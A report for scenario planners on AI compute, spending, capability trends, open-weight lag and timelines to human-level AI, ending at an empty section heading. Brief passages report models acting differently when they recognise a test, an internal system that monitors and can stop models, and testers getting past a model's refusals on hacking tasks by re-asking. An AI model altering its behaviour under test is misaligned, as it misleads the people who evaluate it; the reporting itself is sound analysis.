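ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due to open in 2026 may slip to 2027 or later because of power shortages and other problems. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-year, builders had started only half the sites due to open by December. In late October, a Texas site that Microsoft was waiting for still had no backup generators or cooling equipment. Another, in New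 Jersey, fell behind when its developer couldn't get permits for the generators it had chosen.

Delays of this size would postpone the doubling but probably not prevent it. If every chip went unused for six months until a building was ready, the chips in operation at the end of 2027 would be those sold by the middle of that year. On the current trend, that is 2.5 times the mid-2026 total.

### Spending in 2027

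Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft buy much of this equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending, the money they put into buildings and long-lasting equipment. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter.

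Planners could make two claims about 2027:

- **The four companies will spend more than in 2026.** This would be true if they merely kept spending at the fourth-quarter rate, which comes to $820–900 billion over a year. To make it false, they would have to cut quarterly spending by 12% to 18% and hold it there all year.
- **They will spend at least $1 trillion.** They would have to spend 11% to 22% more per quarter than in the fourth quarter of 2026.

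Contracts support the lower claim. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) that Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services in future years, and has another $152 billion in leases that have not begun and other obligations. Alphabet's finance chief expects capital spending to rise significantly in 2027. *微軟資本支出低於預期！* (2026), from the same site, puts 2027 spending at more than $300 billion, but the finance chief's quoted words contain no number. She promised details with the fourth-quarter results, which makes that announcement a useful signpost.

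The companies have made large changes to their spending plans before. In January 2026 they expected to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by July they expected to spend up to $745 billion. In October the upper figure fell for the first time, by $5 billion, because Microsoft's outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

Financing is the weakest part of the claim. The companies used to pay for data centres out of their own cash flow. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were short by $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. They now depend partly on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds quickly. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) reports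 that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost almost a quarter of their value in one week of autumn 2026. CoreWeave's customers can cancel some contracts if a site opens late, so a construction delay can become a financing problem.

On the other side, customers are paying far more for AI. Understanding AI cites an estimate that the industry's revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. In one payments company's sample, the number of businesses that pay for AI is growing more slowly than the amount each one spends. The industry therefore relies on existing customers continuing to spend more.

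Planners should treat higher spending in 2027 as conditional on investors continuing to lend and buy shares. Analysts expect the four companies and Oracle to spend a combined $1 trillion or well over that year, but a forecast doesn't make the spending happen, so the increase is still uncertain.

Spending also limits compute. The computing power a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. If the four companies' 84% spending growth is typical, combining it with that improvement gives 2.7 times as much new compute in a year, close to the 2.5 times that Epoch AI measured. If spending rose only from $730 billion to $1 trillion in 2027, the same calculation gives about 2.0 times, and installed compute would not quadruple. Nvidia also plans to raise prices to cover the cost of memory, so a dollar may buy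 less compute than the trend implies.

### Why the largest model can fall behind

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train one model, measured in FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010 for the most notable models and attributes it mostly to larger supercomputers.

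Training compute may not rise even when installed compute does. OpenAI's capacity grew about sixteenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, yet in September 2025 Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

Epoch AI attributed this to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then improve it in post-training, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Pre-training used to take nearly all the compute. Once developers learned to get more from post-training, OpenAI could build a better model with less pre-training, but it did not have time to expand post-training enough to make up the difference in compute. Epoch AI did not expect this to last and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

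Developers also use their chips for work such as running experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that a leading developer could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, so the size of its largest run is a choice. Epoch AI adds that organizations other than the leading developers hold much of the world's AI compute.

Physical limits still rule out some very large runs. Suppose each H100-equivalent averages a third of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In 100 days it does

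10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The largest training run Epoch AI had identified by July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run ten times as large would occupy 1.7 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, for 100 days. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, one site could handle such a run by early 2027. Developers could therefore train a model on that scale by the end of 2027, but they may choose not to.

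A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times as large as Grok 4's, would need about 17 million H100-equivalents even if it lasted 200 days. To finish by the end of 2027, it would have to start by the middle of June, when 17 million would be more than a quarter of the world's capacity on the current trend. Planners can treat it as predetermined that nobody will complete a run that large by the end of 2027.

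The fivefold yearly growth will probably not continue. Computing power at the largest site has grown only about 3.3 times a year. Longer training runs account for the rest. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that runs have become about 1.5 times longer each year, and 3.3 × 1.5 is about 5. But runs can't keep getting longer, because at that rate a 100-day run would become a run of over 500 days in four years, and competitors would release several newer models before it finished. Developers could link several sites instead, but data would have to travel between them fast enough.

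### What outsiders don't know about the 2026 models

Leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training compute of their newest models. Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's training compute list in July 2026, when it was a year old, but its rank reflects what companies disclose more than what they built. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest models on Epoch AI's capability index that autumn, may have used several times as much compute as Grok 4, or less than Grok 4.

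Outsiders don't know how the training was split between pre-training and post-training. They also don't know how developers would count compute spent outside the final run, for example on a larger, unreleased model that produced training examples for the released one. Two estimates for the same model could differ widely depending on how this compute is counted.

A claim that nobody can settle is a poor basis for a scenario. A regulator whose rules apply above a certain number of FLOP should treat training compute as a critical uncertainty and could require developers to report it. A planner without that power can instead use a claim about the largest data centre, which satellites can photograph. But the size of a data centre only shows the most that one site could train. Developers can also decide to stop training, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in 2026.

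### How far growth can run by 2030

Lead times are much less useful for predicting 2030. Cleanview notes that a data centre that opens today reflects a decision made two years ago, so most of the sites that will open in 2030 don't exist yet. The 2030 result depends mainly on which projects developers start in 2027 and 2028.

| Sales after mid-2026 | Installed compute at the end of 2030 (mid-2026 = 1) |
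|---|---|
| No growth | 4.8 |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year until the end of 2027, then no growth | 14 |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year until the end of 2027, then 49% a year | 24 |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year throughout | 62 |

The third row shows what would happen if companies stopped increasing their spending after 2027 but chips kept improving at the present rate. The rows differ by a factor of 13, and a grid company that planned for the last row would have built far too much if the first one happened.

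Planners can still claim a minimum increase. If sales never grew again and every chip from before mid-2026 went out of use, installed compute would still be 3.8 times its mid-2026 level. A claim of "at least three times" therefore holds without sales growth, provided that sales don't collapse and no war over Taiwan cuts off chips before 2028.

The 62-fold trend looks much less likely. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and with energy efficiency improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, as Heffernan reports, it would need about 460 GW. The United States would have to supply about 360 GW of that to keep its present share. American developers started building 38 GW of data centres in the past year, twice as much as in the year before. If starts kept doubling every year until late 2028, all American data centres would reach about 350 GW by 2030, and nearly all of that capacity would have to serve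 AI to sustain the trend. If starts stayed at 38 GW a year, the total would be about 200 GW.

The evidence on starts is mixed. Cleanview counted 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026, 8.4 GW in the third, and 4.6 GW in October alone. Three very large buildings made up more than a third of the October figure, so a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

Local opposition and power supply affect these future sites more than those already under construction. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. According to Cleanview, nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and those states hold 41% of planned American capacity. Developers who can't get a grid connection may try to generate their own power, but The Week's *Data centers* lists a shortage of gas turbines among the industry's problems. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked the gas pipeline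 for one Oracle project, and the company gave formal notice that events beyond its control might delay or end it.

Hindustan Times reports that Bernstein considers only about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible, and The Week gives Goldman Sachs's estimate as 50%. Planners should apply these percentages to announced projects, not to the 58 GW under construction.

Capital spending is another reason to expect the trend to break. Understanding AI calculates that five technology companies' capital spending came to 2.3% of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026. If that spending grew by 80% a year for four more years while GDP stayed flat, it would reach about 24% of GDP. Oracle, one of the five, expects its spending to peak by its 2028 financial year and fall the year after.

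Epoch AI's best-known case for continued growth, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), addressed the narrower question of how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. It examined the supply of power, chips and training data, and the time signals need to cross a very large cluster. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible, with power and chips as the tightest limits. A later Epoch AI report, *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?* (2025), also found that developers could keep scaling until 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

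Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives a reason that applies to training. Reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards correct solutions, began as a tiny part of training costs, so developers could increase it tenfold several times at little extra cost. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

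These positions conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI asked what would be possible if developers were willing to pay, while Ord asks whether the next increase will be worth its price. Even the training run Epoch AI considers feasible implies slower growth, because getting from Grok 4 in July 2025 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 would require training compute to grow about threefold a year, compared with fivefold in the recent past.

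How much growth slows depends mostly on revenue, which determines how long investors will pay for larger sites. Planners should vary installed compute in 2030 across their scenarios. A range from about 5 to 25 times the mid-2026 level would cover both a stall in sales and a gradual slowdown. They could add continued growth at the full trend rate as an extreme case, as long as the scenario explains where the power and money come from.

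### Which countries will have the compute

A country's computing power can mean the chips it hosts, the chips its companies own, or the chips its developers rent from elsewhere, and planners must choose which they mean. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

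The claim that the United States will host at least 60% of installed compute at the end of 2027 is close to predetermined. To keep its share that high, the country needs only 56% of new capacity if the world total quadruples and 48% if it doubles. The American share of new capacity was at least 60% in every year from 2022, and most of the sites that will open by 2027 are already under construction. State pauses mostly affect sites where construction has not begun.

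The amount of compute Chinese companies can use is much harder to predict. Many rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, particularly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict these rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Existing providers have ninety days to get one, which gives planners a signpost in mid-February 2027. ChinaTalk considers the rule a landmark but isn't sure that the department will enforce it. A week after the rule came out, President Trump got Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive,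 Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips and espionage. The rule doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

Smuggling could replace some of the lost capacity. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese chip makers are unlikely to fill the rest of the gap soon. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan (2026) cites Epoch AI's view that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. He also notes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, so power is less likely to hold it back. How computing power is divided between countries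 in 2030 therefore depends on export policy and Chinese chip manufacturing, both of which are uncertain.

The verdicts in the table are as of late November 2026. Among the open claims, the 2030 total is critical for a grid company, while the rental rule matters more to a government that wants to know how close Chinese developers are to American ones.

| Claim | What fixes the outcome | What could break it | Verdict |
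|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute at least doubles between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 | Chips already sold, and supply contracts through 2027 | Taiwan's factories stop before spring 2027; far longer building delays | Conditional, and close to predetermined |
| It quadruples over the same period | Nothing beyond the sales trend since 2024 | Spending grows by much less than 70% in 2027 | Open |
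| The four largest spenders spend more in 2027 than in 2026 | Contracts and half-finished sites | Lenders and shareholders withdraw | Conditional |
| They spend at least $1 trillion in 2027 | Nothing yet; company plans due in early 2027 | Late sites, expensive borrowing | Open |
| Someone trains a model with at least 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027 | Nothing; large enough sites are likely by early 2027 | Developers use the chips for other work | Open, and outsiders may never find out |
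| Nobody trains a model with 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 | It would take over a quarter of the world's capacity for 200 days | Much faster growth in chip supply | Predetermined |
| Installed compute at the end of 2030 is at least 3 times its mid-2026 level | Sales at the mid-2026 rate would be enough | War over Taiwan before 2028; a collapse in demand | Conditional |
| It is at least 60 times that level | Nothing; most of the sites do not exist yet | Power, money and local opposition | Open, and unlikely |
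| The United States hosts at least 60% of installed compute at the end of 2027 | Existing chips and sites under construction | Its share of new capacity falls below about 56% | Predetermined |
| Chinese companies lose most of the chips they rent abroad by the end of 2027 | A licence deadline in February 2027 | Weak enforcement, smuggling, rentals inside the United States | Open |

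## Sorting gains in AI capability

Even a planner who knew exactly how many AI chips would be running at the end of 2027 could not say what the models trained on them would be able to do. More computing power lowers a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A lower loss usually brings higher scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models with higher scores can usually complete longer tasks without help, and that ability may eventually change how people work. The historical pattern becomes less regular at each step, so planners have to sort each step separately as predetermined or uncertain.

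### From training loss to effects at work

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses. For a model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that trains on *D* tokens (words or parts of words),

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fits a formula for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. In that formula, no amount of computing power lowers the loss below 1.69. Training takes about 6*ND* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, so increasing both tenfold takes 100 times the compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that increase would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. The model's uncertainty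 about the next token would fall from that of a choice among seven equally likely tokens to that of a choice among six.

Formulas like this let developers predict the loss of a huge training run from a few small ones, but not which new abilities the model will have. The formulas also cover only pre-training, and developers now get much of their improvement from post-training. Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss, since smaller models cost less to run after training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent open-weight models trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 work recommended.

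| Measure | What else affects it | How regular the record is |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Quality of the training text | Follows a formula closely |
| Benchmark scores | Post-training, and which tests people choose | Steady since 2024, after the pace nearly doubled |
| Task time horizon | The same, and which tasks the testers can build | Doubling time between three and seven months, depending on the period |
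| Effects at work | Managers, reviewers, customers and laws | No steady trend |

At work, the gains from AI shrink when finishing a job depends on other people. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Someone still has to review the code, decide to release it and persuade people to use it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) shows a similar gap. The share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Planners therefore cannot infer changes in jobs or output from benchmark results.

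### Epoch AI's capability index

A single benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them, and gives each model one score. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a website that republishes the index. Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is useful to planners only in comparison with another model's.

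The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found a rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave a rate of 14 points a year.

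The trend looks very predictable under Farmer and Lafond's formula. The best score rose by 6.0, 7.3, 8.6 and about 8.5 points in the four half-years to September 2026, when Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. The standard deviation of those changes is about 1.2 points. The formula gives an expected gain of 30 points over the next two years, with a standard deviation of only 3, or 4 after correcting for linked shocks.

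But four changes are a short record, and all of them come from the calm period after the break. A forecaster in February 2024 who extended the old pace of 8 points a year would have expected a best score of about 145 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, about 18 points higher, which is almost the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The oil forecasters of 1978 overestimated growth instead, but they too relied on a period in which the causes of growth had not changed.

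The index itself is also imprecise. Epoch's 90% range for a leading model is usually two or three points either way, and scores change when Epoch adds models and benchmarks and refits the index. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the figures Epoch published in May 2026 and 161.7 by September. The index therefore can't support a claim that depends on a difference of two or three points.

A cautious claim is that the best score will rise by at least 5 points between September 2026 and the end of 2027. Even at the slower pace of the years before 2024, it would rise by more than 10. Developers had also surpassed GPT-6 Astra by November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57 on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Sol is a cheaper model that matched September's GPT-6 Astra. The claim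 that the best score will rise by 18 points, as the trend implies, has much less support, because only the trend supports it.

### Task time horizons and their ceiling

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to real work. It has skilled people time themselves on tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

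METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. If a model completes almost every task in the set, its success rate never falls that far within the data, so the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and one more success or failure can move it by many hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to find people to do them, and timing a month-long task takes a month. METR also warns that it measures some models late and skips others.

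A planner might want to know when a model will have a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. That is ten times the 16-hour figure from METR's March 2026 test of Mythos Preview, or 3.3 doublings.

| Trend | Doubling time | Date of a 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's figures since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Anthropic's reading in June 2026 | About 4 months | Spring 2027 |
| METR's figures since 2019 | About 196 days | Around the end of 2027 |

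All three trends reach the 160-hour threshold by about the end of 2027, but METR's January figures predate a correction that cut recent values by up to 20%, and METR could not confirm the result with its current tasks. If the decision depends on the threshold, the planner should treat the claim as open and watch for a new METR task set.

Progress has already outpaced a related trend. Researchers measured models' time horizon on tasks solved without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The exact figure is uncertain because Astra completed nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the wider range, 8 minutes to an hour, is above the level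 forecast for 2028.

Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A planner who uses test results to predict behaviour at work should allow for this possible difference.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

The price of reaching a given level of ability is easier to forecast than how capable the best model will be, because someone has already reached that level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combines price records from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI and finds that the price of a given benchmark performance has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI found a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the performance level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a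 set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops were also the most recent, and Epoch was unsure they would last.

More recently, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index eleven weeks after Astra's release, at $1.01 a task compared with $6.24. Artificial Analysis ran both models at their most expensive settings, so the cost gap may be narrower for someone who uses Astra at a cheaper setting. Two models with the same average score can also differ on the tasks a particular buyer needs.

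Planners could claim that by the end of 2027 a model as good as GPT-6 Astra will cost no more than a tenth of Astra's price, or about $0.62 a task. Sol's price would have to fall by another 38%. If it fell fivefold a year, the slower rate in *The Price of Progress*, that would take less than four months. If prices fell only because chips became 49% more powerful per dollar each year, it would take until early 2028. Better methods or competition would therefore have to contribute only a little for the claim to hold. It could still fail if a shortage of chips let sellers raise prices, or if a developer is now selling below cost and later stops.

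This claim does not mean that AI will become cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the progress on hard benchmarks has required more expensive models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports beating Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. A company that always buys the strongest model may see its bill rise even as the price of last year's ability falls sharply, so a budget planner has to specify which of these prices the claim is about.

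### How fast algorithms improve

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, partly because researchers measure different things. *The Price of Progress* gets about 3 by taking the fall in the price of running models and removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition. Other estimates compare the compute needed to train models.

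The choice of models matters just as much. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. About six and a half months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on the index with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 86 times less. Compared with GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Kimi K2.5 used only 11 times less and scored almost 2 points lower. Epoch marks its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Moonshot may also have benefited from distillation, which means training on the answers of a stronger model. Its own compute figures would not include the work that someone else paid for to build that model.

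Epoch AI tries to avoid such pairs by using many leading models and estimating statistically how much of the gain came from training compute and how much from software. But compute and software have improved together, so the data fit several different splits. Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the effect of time on cost from that of production.

The split matters to anyone who asks what a shortage of power or money would do to AI progress. Suppose gains in compute and in efficiency multiply, and the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of the result. Training compute has grown fivefold a year. If that growth dropped to twofold:

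- **With efficiency gains of 3 times a year,** the combined growth would drop from 15 to 6 times a year, and the index would rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14.
- **With efficiency gains of 60 times a year,** it would drop from 300 to 120 times a year, and the index would rise by about 12 points.

The real effect could be larger in both cases, because researchers need computing power to find better methods. Developers have several methods they have not yet fully used, so planners can treat continued improvement in efficiency as close to predetermined for the next year or two, but they should treat its rate as uncertain.

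### How soon open-weight models catch up

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own computers. Others publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Once a closed model has shown an ability, an open-weight model usually matches it within months. This spread is the closest match in AI to Wack's example of rain on the upper Ganges, because earlier cases show roughly how long it takes.

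| What researchers compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, released in March 2023 | More than a year |
| Epoch's index, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber tasks, UK tests in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's index of cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

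The GPT-4 figure comes from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which dates the catch-up to the release of Meta's Llama 3 405B. The next big advance was OpenAI's first reasoning models. A capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed only four months later, though it did not fully catch up.

Epoch's average gap of four months may be too short for planning. Epoch also gives the gap as 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two estimates differ partly because the best score rose faster than usual in early 2026. The gap also varies by model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, about four months after the best closed models had passed that level. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 in June, almost seven months after a closed model had passed that level.

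The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests, which used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, and simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a complete attack. An attack on one network required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

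On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model of the same age. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models in 2025. It gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

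Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at one of the networks cost roughly $85 with either of the Claude models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards rarely hindered the testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

A finding that open-weight models are months behind closed ones can sound more reassuring than it is, because someone who defends a hospital's network needs to know when a given ability will be available to everyone. For that, the length of the lag matters more than the ranking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That is consistent with AISI's results, because the closed models had kept improving.

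In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability it had seen, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of 4 to 7 months would bring that ability to open-weight models between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps. In mid-October, Epoch AI placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That is around the time of the jumps, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 matches the closed models from before or after them. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

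Water has to flow downstream, but companies can decide not to publish. The claim that open-weight models will catch up therefore depends on several conditions:

- **Developers keep releasing weights.** Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch lists Muse Spark, the model that replaced them, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba also offers Qwen3-Max only that way, though it publishes other models.
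- **They can get enough computing power.** The American rule on renting chips abroad affects the Chinese companies that now lead in open weights.
- **They can keep learning from closed models.** OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against distillation, according to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
- **Governments allow it.** The White House's voluntary framework for testing models reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One critic it quotes says that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

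Planners could claim that an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 score by the end of 2027. That allows almost 16 months, about as long as the GPT-4 case took and more than twice the recent lags. If the conditions hold, that outcome is close to predetermined. When somebody will use such a model for a serious attack is a separate question, just as the height of the water was for Wack.

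### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. If this makes research much faster, progress could accelerate well beyond any of the trends above. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings made by its own models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

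GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is the first publicly available model that OpenAI rates as "High" for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. Before using it more widely inside the company, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that monitors its models and can stop them. These are the companies' own measures. They show that AI does more of the work, but they don't show that the work as a whole goes faster.

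A simple calculation shows why the two can differ. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, making research only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% instantly, research would be ten times as fast. The speedup stays small for a long time and then grows quickly, so past trends could give little warning of it. The real speedup may be smaller, because researchers often wait for experiments to finish, and AI assistants can't shorten that wait without more chips.

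Outside tests have been less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. However, Exame reported in September 2026 on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who found that AI would automate research projects lasting several months by mid-2028 if some tentative extrapolations hold.

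If feedback were already strong, the capability index should be speeding up. Its half-yearly gains rose from 6.0 to about 8.5 points, but the last two were almost equal, and the errors in the scores are large enough to produce such a pattern by chance. Two consecutive half-years with gains above 12 points would be a useful signpost. Until then, planners should treat the strength of feedback as uncertain and write at least one scenario in which the pace rises sharply.

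### When broadly human-level systems arrive

Forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of work differ by decades, partly because forecasters define the event differently. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much stricter definition, under which the AI must do better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming that such a system arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

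People also disagree about which trend to extend. AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI development and wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gave a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for METR's horizons in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Forecasters who expect this to continue until AI can do months of work alone will get an early date, while those who give more weight to AI's effects at work, where no steady trend exists, will get a late one. The Forecasting Research Institute has noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

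These dates can only be estimates, so planners should not use the same one in every scenario. The timing is critical for a government deciding how to fund universities over twenty years, but may be unimportant to a company choosing next year's software.

### When developers stop

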